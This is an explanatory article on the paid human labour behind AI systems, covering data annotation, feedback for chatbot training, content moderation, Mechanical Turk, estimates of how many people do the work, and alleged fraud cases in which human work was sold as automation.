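# Human-in-the-loop AI and crowd labour: how people stand in for automation, and whether the work is exploitative

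## What does "human in the loop" mean, and who does the work?

"Human in the loop" describes a system designed so that people supply, check or complete part of what a machine does. In the artificial intelligence (AI) industry, those people are often paid workers. They draw outlines around pedestrians in street photographs, pick the better of two chatbot answers, or watch reported videos and decide which ones break a website's rules. Paid human labour that produces, labels, checks or filters data for AI systems is called data work. It becomes crowd work when a company splits it into small tasks and offers them through an online platform to many interchangeable workers, who are usually paid per task.

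Much of this labour happens in countries such as Kenya, India, the Philippines and Venezuela, for companies based mainly in the United States. Many researchers and worker organisations call it exploitative. Others, including development agencies, see it as a source of income for people with few alternatives. The industry's preferred term for the workers, "human in the loop", does little to explain what they do.

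### Three uses of one phrase

Engineers use "human in the loop" for the design choice of giving a person a step that is easy for people but hard or expensive to do with software. Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera of Amazon gave an early example in ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers. Software picked several candidate street photographs of each address in a business directory, and a person chose the best one. The person is one component of this design and has no special authority over the rest of it.

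In policy debates, "human in the loop" usually means a safeguard in which a person sees the machine's output before it takes effect and can overrule it. For example, a benefits officer can reject a program's recommendation to stop a payment. The safeguard works only if the officer knows the facts of the case, has time to look at them and has the power to say no.

Labour economists also use "human in the loop" to describe a workforce. *Development of AI*, an International Labour Organization (ILO) brief by Rani, Gobel and Dhir (2024), applies the term to the workers who collect, annotate and verify data. *The Artificial Intelligence illusion*, by Rani and Dhir, describes a "human-in-the-loop" model that depends on low-paid and precarious tasks.

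The safeguard meaning of the phrase can make the paid work sound reassuring too. A customer who hears that a product keeps a human in the loop may well picture the benefits officer, when the human may be an annotator who has never learned what the product is. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* recounts a 2023 investigation by The Verge, a technology news site, in which some Kenyan workers on projects with code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst" did not know what their labels were for. Experts consulted in Africa for *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study for GIZ, Germany's state development agency, complained of the same problem among workers who draw boxes around objects all day.

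On a crowd-work platform, the worker is the one who can be overruled, because the requester (the client who posts the tasks) accepts or rejects the worker's answer. Some data workers review a model's answers for accuracy and safety, which overlaps with oversight. But a reviewer who marks an answer as dangerous only adds a record to a dataset, and cannot recall the answer or delay the product's release.

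### What the tasks feed into

Most annotation, or labelling of data, is done for supervised learning. Suppose a carmaker wants software that can distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist. A worker labels each pedestrian and cyclist in thousands of street images. During training, the model produces its own answer for an image, and a program measures the error by comparing that answer with the worker's label. The program then adjusts the model according to the size of the error, which it could not calculate without the label.

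Rani and colleagues cite an object-recognition project, begun in 2007, for which about 49,000 workers in 167 countries labelled 3.2 million images. Labelling a single street image can take a worker up to two hours if every part of it has to be assigned to an object. Sometimes workers have to make the data as well. In Brazil, researchers found people taking more than 250 photographs of dog excrement, at a few cents each, to train a robot vacuum cleaner to avoid it.

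Training a chatbot requires a different kind of judgement. A language model first learns from a huge body of unlabelled text, which teaches it to continue a passage but not which of two fluent continuations is more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, workers teach it this by comparing answers. A worker might read two answers to "How long should I boil an egg?", one giving times for soft and hard yolks and the other discussing the history of farming, and mark the first as better. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. In the usual version, if two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(*a*−*b*)). Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. They ask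 workers for comparisons because people find it easier to say which answer is better than to put a consistent number on each.

Content moderation means reviewing material against rules in order to remove it, restrict it or train a filter. If a moderator decides that a video breaks a rule against graphic violence, the website takes it down. The company can also keep the decision as a label and use many such labels to train software to catch similar videos before anyone reports them. Makers of chatbots use the same method on text. Rani and colleagues cite Time magazine's finding that OpenAI sent such work to Sama, an outsourcing firm with staff in Kenya.

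In all these cases, the worker's judgement goes into a system that will later run with less human help. In other products, people do the advertised task itself while the customer believes a machine does it, a practice known as AI impersonation.

### Amazon Mechanical Turk and the start of crowd work

Amazon Mechanical Turk, the best-known crowd-work platform, grew out of a problem with duplicate product pages. Around 2000, as Amazon expanded beyond books, tens of thousands of them were appearing on its site. Its engineers tried to write software to remove them and gave up, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Mechanical Turk Revisited*. A person can see at a glance that two pages show the same can opener, but it was difficult to organise enough people to look. Venky Harinarayan, an Amazon manager, patented a "hybrid machine/human computing arrangement" in which a central computer divides the job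 into pieces, perhaps a hundred pages of can openers at a time, and sends them over the internet to people who return their answers separately.

Amazon announced a version of Mechanical Turk for outside customers on 2 November 2005. *Announcing Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2005) described the service as a reversal of roles, in which a computer program requests a task and a person returns the result. It called what customers would get "Artificial Artificial Intelligence". The phrase is fairly accurate, because the customer's software receives an answer that appears to come from an intelligent machine but was written by a person.

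Amazon Mechanical Turk is named after the Turk, a chess-playing "automaton" that Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1769, with a human chess master hidden inside. Barr and Cabrera openly embraced the comparison, writing in ACM Queue that their service "presents a mechanical front to conceal, or abstract, the human processing power". Programmers use "abstract" to mean hiding details that a user does not need. The service was convenient for them because paying a stranger to look at a picture took the same few lines of code as calling another computer. The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri later called labour hidden behind apparently automatic services "ghost work".

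Barr and Cabrera illustrate how this works with the question "Is there a dog in this picture?" The requester sets a price of at least one US cent and deposits the money in advance, plus 10 per cent for Amazon. The platform offers the picture to five different workers. Once three of them agree, the requester can take their answer as correct, and each worker gets paid when the requester approves the work. If no majority emerges, the question is probably ambiguous. This system catches careless workers cheaply, but a careful worker who notices what the others missed is outvoted.

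People used Mechanical Turk for much more than AI. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, lists surveys, data collection and government work alongside AI training and content moderation. Kauffman joined in 2015, when an illness made working from home necessary, and relied on the platform as a full-time job. Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *Digital Labor*, a review of 143 research papers, also caution that some crowd tasks are unrelated to AI.

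An undated figure in Amazon's documentation put Mechanical Turk's workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries. In 2018 the company tried to reposition the platform as an annotation tool for AI developers, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. It stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026 and announced in August that Mechanical Turk would close permanently on 30 September, citing only an "assessment". By then rivals had taken over much of the business. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the companies that now recruit people to train models.

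### How the work reaches people now

Open platforms such as Clickworker and Microworkers still follow the Mechanical Turk pattern, in which requesters post tasks and workers choose among them as independent contractors.

A vendor-run platform puts another company between the client and the workers. Scale AI, for example, sells finished datasets to AI developers and has passed the labelling to workers through a subsidiary called Remotasks. Workers on such platforms often complete training modules before they can take harder jobs, such as marking objects in the laser scans that self-driving cars use. They deal with the vendor and may never learn who the client is. Privacy International notes that Remotasks and Scale AI did not mention each other on their websites.

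Outsourcing firms employ or contract data workers, often in an office with supervisors and shifts. Some, such as Teleperformance, offer data work among many other services, while Sama in Kenya and Uganda and CloudFactory in Nepal specialise in data for AI. GIZ finds that workers at outsourcing firms have somewhat more stability than those on labour platforms, and colleagues in the same room to talk to, but are also watched more closely. Companies commonly outsource content moderation to such firms, and the Philippines alone has tens of thousands of moderators working for Western platforms.

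The newest way to hire these workers is through companies that recruit experts. General annotators can label a cyclist, but developers who want a model to read medical scans or draft contracts look for doctors and lawyers to write and grade the examples. Mercor, one of these recruiters, had more than 30,000 contractors in 2026, according to a newsletter, AI for Social Impact's *Data Workers*.

Some arrangements don't fit these types. Microsoft staff use an internal system to post small tasks for outside workers, whom other vendors recruit. In September 2025, Uber began a pilot that offers labelling and similar tasks to its drivers in 12 Indian cities.

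The workers are mostly young and well educated for such repetitive tasks. In the ILO surveys that Rani and colleagues use, the average age in developing countries was around 27 to 32, and about 47 per cent of the workers had specialised in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. One annotator of medical scans in India said she relied mainly on biology from her tenth year of school. The global survey dates from 2017 and covers only microtask platforms, but the ILO's 2022 surveys in India and Kenya, which include outsourcing firms, had similar results. American annotators are also highly educated. Scale AI reports that 84 per cent of respondents in *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), a study it commissioned from Oxford Economics, had at least a bachelor's degree.

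### How many people do it

No one has a reliable count of these workers. The most widely cited estimate, from the World Bank, is roughly 150 to 430 million. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* gives this as the number of "data laborers". In a film trailer that Democracy Now! broadcast in August 2026, the researcher Milagros Miceli gives the same range for data workers.

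*Working Without Borders* (Datta, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the World Bank study, estimated that between 154 and 435 million people do online gig work of any kind, including logo designers, software developers, translators, bookkeepers and management consultants. Microtasks such as image tagging and surveys are one of eight types of work in the study, so it is a mistake to read the total as a count of microtaskers. *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* (Casilli, 2023) noted soon after the study came out that the figure covers freelancing as well as microtasks, but this did little to stop the misreading.

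Even as a count of gig workers, the range is unreliable because its two ends measure different things. The low figure is an estimate of registered workers. The World Bank team found worker numbers for around 60 per cent of the platforms, predicted the rest from web traffic, and divided the total by 1.83, the average number of platforms on which a worker had registered. Many people who register never do a task. The team's estimate of active workers is far lower, though the chapter is inconsistent, giving 52 million in the body and 60 million in the conclusion.

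The high figure comes from a short survey shown to internet users in 17 countries who landed on dead or mistyped web addresses. Of the 7,015 people who completed it, 956 had done online gig work in the previous 12 months. The team scaled this result up to 412.5 million people outside North America and added about 22 million for North America from older research. Roughly 106 million of the total were marginal workers, who spent less than ten hours a week on gigs and earned less than a quarter of their income from them. When the team checked its approach against Vietnam's official labour force survey, its full count was more than four times higher than the official data implied.

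The range includes some people who don't do data work, such as the logo designers, and leaves out some who do. A moderator employed by an outsourcing firm in Manila, for example, falls outside the definition because they do not find work through a gig platform.

Narrower counts are hard to combine. In *Teaching AI to think*, written for the hiring company Deel, Cunningham (2026) puts the number of "AI trainers" at just over 70,000 at the end of 2025, but this new job title leaves out most of the older workforce. Appen, a data company, has advertised a "crowd" of more than a million. Adding such numbers would count some people several times. The news agency AFP, for example, interviewed a Venezuelan woman in Colombia who works for five labelling platforms. The total would also include many people who do no work. An earlier study cited by Datta and colleagues estimated that only 8.6 per cent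 of registered online workers had ever completed any work. At that rate, only 86,000 people in a crowd of a million would have done so. GIZ gives the total as "millions of human workers", and the available counts do not justify anything more exact.

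## When do people do work that is sold as automation?

A company that sells automation may still rely on people because its software does not work yet, fails on some cases, or costs more than people do. Customers usually cannot tell whether people are involved or why. The writer Astra Taylor coined "fauxtomation" in 2018 for technology whose makers exaggerate how much it does without people.

### Preparation, verification and impersonation

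In *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) sort the small paid tasks behind AI into three functions. One is preparation, which means producing or labelling data to train a model. For example, some French workers recorded themselves asking a virtual assistant about the weather in five different ways.

Verification means checking the output of a system already in use. A transcriber the researchers call J. spent six months listening to short recordings of people talking to a virtual assistant. She compared each one with the assistant's transcription and corrected the mistakes.

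Impersonation means that people do the task in place of some or all of the software. A former intern told the researchers that people in Madagascar did all the work behind a start-up's personalised luxury travel recommendations, which it sold as generated from customers' social media.

The researchers did their fieldwork in France in 2017 and 2018. They posted a questionnaire as a paid task on Foule Factory, a French crowd-work platform, and received 908 complete responses. The typology uses only one of the questions, which asked workers to describe their latest task. The researchers invited 72 respondents to follow-up interviews. They also interviewed 14 French workers on international platforms, three African workers with French clients, and a few clients and platform owners. In addition, they studied how the platforms advertised themselves.

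This evidence is much stronger for preparation than for impersonation. Many workers could describe labelling images or recording sentences, but most did not know what their answers were for, so they could not say whether they were standing in for a machine. The accounts of impersonation came mainly from people in the industry, including the disappointed intern and a Paris entrepreneur complaining about his competitors. "Madagascar is the leader in French artificial intelligence," he said. The study gives good reason to believe that impersonation happens, but we cannot tell from it how often.

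A single product can involve all three functions. Julie Desk, a French start-up, sold an assistant that scheduled meetings by email. For the first eight months its creators answered every request by hand, which was impersonation. They then used the patterns they had noticed to write the software, so the same work was also preparation. Later, according to the company, the software handled 80 per cent of requests correctly and staff corrected the rest. Staff still approved every reply before it was sent.

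That last arrangement resembles verification, except that a person corrected the answers before customers received them. Tubaro and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is blurred when people correct errors in real time. A useful test is whether the person acts before or after the customer gets the result. J.'s corrections came afterwards and could only improve later versions of the assistant. At Julie Desk, the approval was part of the service, so human work had to grow with the number of emails.

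### How software passes a case to a person

Many products involve people only in the cases that the software is likely to get wrong. The usual method is confidence routing. Suppose a program has to decide whether a photograph shows a dog:

1. The model gives "dog" a score of 90 per cent and "another animal" 10 per cent.
2. The program compares the higher score with a threshold that the developers have chosen, say 95 per cent.
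3. Because 90 is below the threshold, the program sends the photograph to a worker, who answers "dog". A score of 97 would have gone straight to the customer.
4. The customer receives the worker's answer in the same form as an automatic one, perhaps a little later.
5. The company may keep the photograph and the worker's answer as training data. If retraining works, the model will give similar photographs higher scores, and fewer of them will go to workers.

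Google Duplex, an assistant that phones restaurants to book tables, handed a call to a human operator when the software could not complete it. As of May 2019, people placed as many as a quarter of its calls. Annotation companies also divide work between software and people. Figure Eight, one of the platforms that Tubaro and colleagues studied, advised its clients to let computers label the high-confidence items and have people label the rest.

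The threshold is a business decision. A higher threshold catches more mistakes but sends more cases to paid workers. No threshold catches the mistakes the model makes with high confidence, so a company that wants to find those mistakes must also have people check a sample of high-scoring cases.

Amazon's warehouses use a similar system on a very large scale. *The eyes of Amazon* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2022) draws on interviews with 33 current and former Amazon employees, 21 of whom reviewed video. Cameras film warehouse workers putting products on shelves, and software records where each product goes. When the software fails, a reviewer in India or Costa Rica watches the video and marks the product's location. The software then learns from the reviewer's answer.

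Automation with a small failure rate can still require a large workforce. Amazon said its algorithm was 95 per cent accurate. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, people had to check the remaining cases, so reviewers were sent millions of images and videos a day. Some reviewers checked as many as 8,000 videos a day, and even at that pace, checking a million videos in a day would take 125 people. The reporters asked nine warehouse workers about the reviews, and only one knew that reviewers in other countries might see the footage.

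People can help robots and vehicles remotely in much the same way. When a lane is blocked, for example, a Waymo driverless car can send a question to a remote worker. The worker answers or suggests a route, but the car still does the driving. Waymo told US senators in February 2026 that some of these workers are in the Philippines. Staff at 1X, which began taking orders for its home robot Neo in October 2025, can go further and control the robot themselves for chores it has not learned, by appointment with the owner.

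### When people are cheaper

Even if a company could automate a task, it may not be worth the money. Let *F* be the cost of developing the software, *h* the cost of having a person handle one case, and *m* the cost of running the software on one case. Each automated case saves *h* − *m*, so the software pays for itself after *N* cases:

*N* = *F*/(*h* − *m*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the software costs $2 million to develop, a person costs $0.50 per case and the software costs $0.10 per case. The software saves $0.40 per case, so the company breaks even after 5 million cases. A retailer with a million orders a month would break even in five months, while a start-up with 10,000 would need more than 40 years.

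Lower wages raise the break-even point. If the company can hire people for $0.20 per case, the saving from automation drops to $0.10 per case, and the company needs 20 million cases to break even. Tubaro and colleagues make the general point that companies have a reason to use people as long as people can do the task more cheaply than AI.

Confidence routing changes the calculation again, because the company pays for the software on every case and for a person on some of them. If a share *r* of cases still goes to people, the saving per case is (1 − *r*)*h* − *m*. With the original figures, the company breaks even at about 5.3 million cases if 5 per cent go to people, and at 40 million if 70 per cent do. At 80 per cent or more, it never recovers its costs. Investors therefore want to know how often a person has to step in, and a struggling company might be tempted to misreport it.

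A start-up that is short of money may find it cheaper to pay people to do a task than to automate it, because labelled training data adds to the cost of development. According to Tubaro and colleagues, around 2020 it cost one or two cents to have a worker categorise an image, less than ten cents to have a box drawn around an object, and a few dollars to have every pixel of an image assigned to an object. At $3 each, half a million images labelled pixel by pixel would cost $1.5 million, and having several workers label each one would multiply that cost.

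The formula leaves out the possibility that the software won't work even after the company has paid for it. The company may then have nothing to sell except the work of the people it had planned to use only temporarily.

### Nate and Presto

Prosecutors say that Nate, a shopping app Albert Saniger founded in 2018, sold human work as automation. A user who liked a pair of trainers on a retailer's website could tap "buy" in the app, and Nate's AI would supposedly choose the size, enter the address and payment details, and confirm the order. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, announced fraud charges against Saniger in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. Prosecutors allege that the app's automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre entered the purchases by hand.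 Nate had bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but never got it to complete purchases consistently.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, sued Saniger at the same time. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an investor asked him in February 2020 how often a human needed to get involved. Saniger replied that the automation succeeded 93 to 97 per cent of the time, and more than 99 per cent on the sites that mattered most. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders at that point. The investor put in $4 million about five weeks later.

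Trying the app would not have exposed the problem, because an order that a person enters quickly looks the same to the buyer as an automated one. An employee of the same investor had made a test purchase, which appeared to work. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors so that workers could complete those people's orders promptly.

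According to the SEC, an employee told Saniger in June 2021 that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That autumn Nate began using bots, simple programs that work only on websites that engineers have prepared them for. Saniger had dismissed bots in his presentation to investors because they crash when a retailer changes its site. Nate raised more than $42 million in total. It closed in January 2023, several months after the technology news site The Information had questioned its use of AI.

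Saniger pleaded not guilty and was released on a $250,000 bond, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). *The First Real Test* (June 2026), a review of the case by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, gives the explanation that Saniger allegedly offered after the news report. On this account, Nate used "humans-in-the-loop" only for payment risk, data labelling, training and "edge cases" in which the software could not complete a purchase. Those are all common uses of human labour in AI, and the dispute is over whether people handled only the exceptions or almost everything.

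As of June 2026, the case had not reached trial and the allegations were unproven. The criminal court's next conference was scheduled for 5 November. Quinn Emanuel call the case the first about AI claims to head towards a trial instead of a settlement.

The evidence about Presto Automation is firmer because the SEC published formal findings, although Presto settled without admitting or denying them. Presto sold a voice system that took drive-through orders. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version of Presto's own technology turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to workers in places such as the Philippines and India, who entered every order. The system then converted the confirmation into speech, so the customer heard only a machine voice. Presto began testing a more advanced version in June 2023, but people still had to enter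 about 70 per cent of orders.

Presto had told investors that its product eliminated "human order taking" and had a "non-intervention" rate above 95 per cent, but the rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff. Gizmodo reported that in August 2023 Presto advertised orders taken "without any human intervention", and that four months later it had changed the wording to "without any restaurant staff intervention". Some executives had seen the problem much earlier, and in January 2023 one warned that the company was giving investors its accuracy figures without telling them that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

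The two cases also differ legally. The SEC accuses Saniger of deceiving investors knowingly or recklessly, while its findings against Presto rest on a provision about misleading statements that does not require proof of intent. But both cases are about protecting investors. If Nate had told its investors about the call centre, the contractors could have done the same work for the same pay, and there would have been no fraud case.

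### Amazon's Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out is a checkout system for shops without cashiers. Cameras and weight sensors record what each customer takes from the shelves, and the customer gets a receipt after leaving. In April 2024 Amazon began removing the system from its US grocery stores, and many people online came to believe that workers in India had been secretly watching shoppers and ringing up their purchases.

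The claim grew out of an article that The Information had published almost a year earlier. Its reporters found that, as of mid-2022, more than 1,000 people in India had jobs that included labelling images and videos to train the system and double-checking some transactions. Hardly anyone paid attention at the time, and when the story spread in 2024, The Information complained that online media had distorted it. Entrepreneur, for instance, described the reviewers as off-site "cashiers" who watched what shoppers picked up and put down.

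DeepLearning.AI's *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* cites a report by The Information that Amazon's system needed about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales in mid-2022. Amazon's target was 20 to 50, so the actual number was about 14 times the top of the target range.

Amazon said reports of reviewers "watching from afar" were untrue. It said its staff labelled shopping data to improve the software and did not watch live video to produce receipts. But Amazon had also acknowledged to The Information that staff validated some transactions. According to Entrepreneur, an Amazon spokesman said this happened in "a small minority" of shopping visits.

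The two accounts differ more in tone than in substance. The figure of 700 is from 2022 and counts reviews, several of which could come from one large shop, while the "small minority" is from 2024 and refers to visits. Amazon could have settled the matter by giving the share of visits that people checked, but its spokesman's statement contained no number. It is fair to conclude that in 2022 the system depended on people far more than Amazon had planned. But there is no good evidence that workers in India did a cashier's job by video, which is different from double-checking what software has recorded.

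Amazon may have removed the system for reasons other than human review. It said customers doing a large weekly shop preferred to see a running total, which its smart trolleys could show. Other retailers have kept buying Just Walk Out. Amazon counted more than 140 of their locations in 2024 and more than 360 in January 2026, when it announced the closure of its own Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh stores. A system that still needed 700 reviews per 1,000 sales would be expensive to run in that many places, so the rate has probably fallen.

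### What counts as deception

The cases differ in what the company says about its workers. Lying about them to get money is fraud, which is what prosecutors allege Saniger committed. Other companies sell the human help openly. Amazon Mechanical Turk offered customers people's answers from the start, and a buyer of the Neo robot knows that a stranger may sometimes steer it around the house.

Many products lie in between, because the company makes no false claim but doesn't mention the workers either. The virtual assistant that J. checked was real software, but its users did not know that someone might listen to their recordings, and J. herself complained about the loss of privacy. Not mentioning the workers can also mislead people if the rest of the advertising leads them to assume that no one is involved, as Presto's did.

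Not telling customers that people do the work also affects the workers. Rani and Williams of the ILO argue in *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* that data workers are vulnerable to poor conditions partly because the people who use AI never see them. Customers who don't know that a product relies on workers have no reason to ask how much those workers earn.

It is hard to say how common hidden human labour is. The figure people often cite comes from the investment firm MMC Ventures, which reviewed more than 2,800 supposed AI start-ups in Europe in 2019. As Tubaro and colleagues recount, it found evidence of AI that matched the company's offering in about 60 per cent of them. Newspapers emphasised the other 40 per cent, but the lack of such evidence does not show that those companies used hidden human labour.

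But MMC Ventures looked for evidence of AI and did not count workers. A start-up where it found no such evidence may run ordinary software with rules that a programmer wrote, have AI that the survey missed, or have no working product. Quinn Emanuel describe two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that paid penalties in 2024 after the SEC found that they had advertised AI capabilities they did not have. There was no suggestion in either case that hidden workers were involved. A company among the 60 per cent could also use real AI and still send half its cases to people. The survey therefore gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for how common AI impersonation is.

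### How companies promote the arrangement

Companies that do talk about their workers usually say that they ensure accuracy. Lionbridge, a data company, advertised "Machine intelligence, powered by humans". Amazon defended Just Walk Out by saying that human reviewers are common wherever an AI system "places a high value on accuracy". The claim is often true. Tubaro and colleagues interviewed African workers who corrected software's errors in reading scanned documents, and a business that digitises its invoices needs the amounts to be right.

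A buyer can learn little about software from the combined accuracy of the software and the people helping it. In January 2022 a Presto executive wrote that "with humans" the system could reach 95 per cent or more, according to the SEC. Presto was only beginning to develop its own voice technology at the time. To judge such a product, a buyer needs to know both how accurate it is and how many of the cases people handled.

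Another common claim is that the human work is a stage in training the software. This is plausible because every correction can become a training example, and Julie Desk's software did begin with its creators' own emails. If the claim is true, the share of cases going to people will fall, which a buyer can check. At Presto, that share fell from all orders to about 70 per cent with the newer version, which was still far from the product Presto had advertised. At Nate, if the SEC is right, two years of manual orders had produced almost no automation.

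Some companies also promote the work as job creation. Julie Desk's founders called the continuing need for people "positive for the future" because it would create jobs for "AI Trainers" and "AI Supervisors". These jobs exist, but any gain has to be counted net of the jobs that the product replaces. The Star's *AI-powered drive-thru is actually run almost entirely by humans* (2023) reported that Presto pitched its system to restaurants that wanted to escape rising wages. A restaurant that bought it could do without an order-taker on site, while someone in the Philippines typed in the order.

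The promise of jobs also conflicts with the promise that people are needed only while the system is being trained. Most of the jobs will disappear if the training succeeds. If they last, the client is still paying for human labour and should compare the price with the cost of hiring people directly.

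## Will better AI make this labour unnecessary?

Companies that use people to make up for weak software usually say they will need fewer of them as the software improves. Several researchers doubt this, because attempts at automation keep creating new work for people. Often the companies are talking about particular tasks, and the researchers about the total demand for human work. The job of drawing boxes around cyclists in images may disappear even while AI developers spend more than ever on data produced by people, and that money may go to doctors and programmers instead of the people who drew the boxes.

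### The case that the need will last

Gray and Suri (2019) describe a "paradox of automation's last mile" in their book *Ghost Work*. The last mile is the set of tasks that people can already do and software cannot. Engineers pay people to do these tasks and use their answers to train the software. The engineers then try to automate something harder and need people again, so new temporary jobs keep appearing.

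Uber's attempt to automate identity checks, for example, created a new job for people. In 2016 Uber began asking drivers for selfies, which software compares with the photograph on file. If a driver has just shaved off his beard, the software may not recognise him, and a worker in a city such as Hyderabad has to decide quickly whether both pictures show the same man. Gray and Suri say this happened about 13,000 times a day in the United States.

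Gray and Suri spent five years on their research, which included more than 200 interviews with workers in the United States and India. The research is good evidence that automation created such jobs in the 2010s, but it can't show that automation always will. They write that "we can't be sure" whether anyone will ever complete the last mile. If they are right about the pattern, machines will take over one task after another, but workers will move on to the next task and total demand for human labour won't fall.

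The informatics researchers Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi are more interested in pay. They coined the word "heteromation" for systems that leave critical tasks to people for little or no reward. In *Heteromation and its (dis)contents*, they say such systems bring back the people whom earlier automation displaced. In *Automation and Heteromation* (2017), they count Mechanical Turk, self-service checkouts and online reviews as examples. Someone still has to scan the groceries at a self-service checkout, but the customer now does it unpaid. Nemer and Sobral (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, apply the idea to annotation, content moderation and fact-checking.

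The theory of heteromation predicts that companies will keep needing people and will look for ways to pay them less, but it gives no time frame. Ekbia and Nardi (2018), in *From Form to Content*, point out that Uber was planning to replace even its low-paid drivers with automated vehicles, and they leave open whether such arrangements can last.

The strongest claim comes from Casilli (2021), who argues in *Waiting for robots* that AI systems will "never be 'fully' automated" and will always need some human intervention. In his view, automation moves work to people who earn little or nothing. Google, for instance, has asked web users to prove they are human by picking out traffic lights, and has used their answers to improve the vision systems of its driverless cars. In an interview for Arets's *The myth of automation*, Casilli says data work is not temporary, because developers have to keep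 retraining their systems, adapting them to customers and checking them for errors.

But "some human intervention" could mean very little. A system that once needed 10,000 annotators and now needs ten engineers would still require it. Casilli also says the number of data workers is still growing. He puts it at about 150 million, but that figure covers online gig workers of every kind.

There is a better argument for lasting demand. The number of cases that people handle, *H*, depends on the total number of cases, *N*, and the share that software passes on, *r*:

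*H* = *N* × *r*

Better software lowers *r*, but it also makes each case cheaper, which may raise *N*. Casilli cites the economist David Autor's study of cash machines. The machines took over counting money, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and the number of bank employees rose. Their work shifted from handling cash to advising customers. Whether the same happens in data work depends on whether *N* grows enough to offset the fall in *r*. If *r* falls from 100 to 50 per cent, *N* has to double for people to have as much work as before, and if *r* falls to 10 per cent, *N* has to grow tenfold.

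### How AI can do the annotators' work

The simplest way to do without annotators is to have a model write the labels. A developer who wants to sort a million customer complaints by topic can give a language model the list of topics and a short instruction, then use its answers directly or train a smaller, cheaper model on them. People may still label a few thousand complaints so the developer can measure how often the model is wrong.

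Replacing crowd workers with AI was already practical for some tasks in 2023. That year, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli of the University of Zurich had ChatGPT label tweets and news articles. It was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average than Mechanical Turk workers, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. Today's models are far better, so the result is mainly of historical interest. But the researchers needed trained human annotators to produce the correct answers they used to score both the crowd workers and ChatGPT.

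Models can also supply the feedback used to train a chatbot. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, people write a list of principles instead of judging each pair of answers. A model reads the pairs and picks the answer in each that fits the principles better, and developers use these choices to train the reward model. Anthropic's first version used the model's choices only for harmlessness, and people still compared answers for helpfulness.

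For some tasks a program can check the answer, so no one has to compare anything. Suppose a model is learning to fix software bugs:

1. The model writes a repair.
2. A program runs the repaired software through a set of tests.
3. The model receives a reward of 1 if the software passes and 0 if it fails.
4. Training makes the choices that led to a reward more likely next time.

A model can try to fix the same bug thousands of times without a human rater. Developers have extended this approach with "environments", simulated websites or office programs in which a model practises a longer job, such as processing a refund. A program then checks the result.

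Gray and Suri argued that AI had mastered the board game go because go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which most everyday tasks do not. Their examples of tasks that need human judgement included choosing a good wedding venue and correctly amending a tax return. Choosing a venue is still a matter of taste, but a program can check much of a tax return, so the difference between tasks that depend on taste and tasks that a program can check matters more than it seemed to in 2019.

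People also have to write the problems and the tests, and they make mistakes. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software problems for measuring models, and found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems it examined (59.4 per cent), according to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on the data industry. Programmers had already screened the set by hand. A faulty test does more harm in training than in measurement, because the model learns to pass the test even where it is wrong.

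Moderation has changed in a similar way. Older filters learned each rule from thousands of labelled examples, so a new rule required new labels. A language model can immediately apply a written rule supplied with the post. If a website decides to allow pictures of breastfeeding, its staff can rewrite a paragraph of instructions instead of commissioning a new dataset.

### Whether moderation stays human

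Moderation is a good test of the last-mile argument because Gray herself has used it as an example. CFR's *The Robots are Coming, but We’ll Still Have a Global Digital Underclass* recounts a conversation during the Covid-19 pandemic in which she said that AI falls short without people when the work is irregular or requires interpretation, as moderation does.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, no longer agrees. In May 2025 it said language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported the same month that Meta would cut back on the outside companies that supply its moderators, which have included Accenture.

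At Meta, language models have quickly taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people, according to Financial Times figures in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, and the company planned to raise the share above 90 per cent for some types of content by the end of the year. At 90 per cent, the number of requests would have to grow tenfold to leave people with as much of that work as before. Reports of shrinking teams suggest that this has not happened. One employee told the Guardian that moderation now ran on "skeleton teams", some of which had at times lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*).

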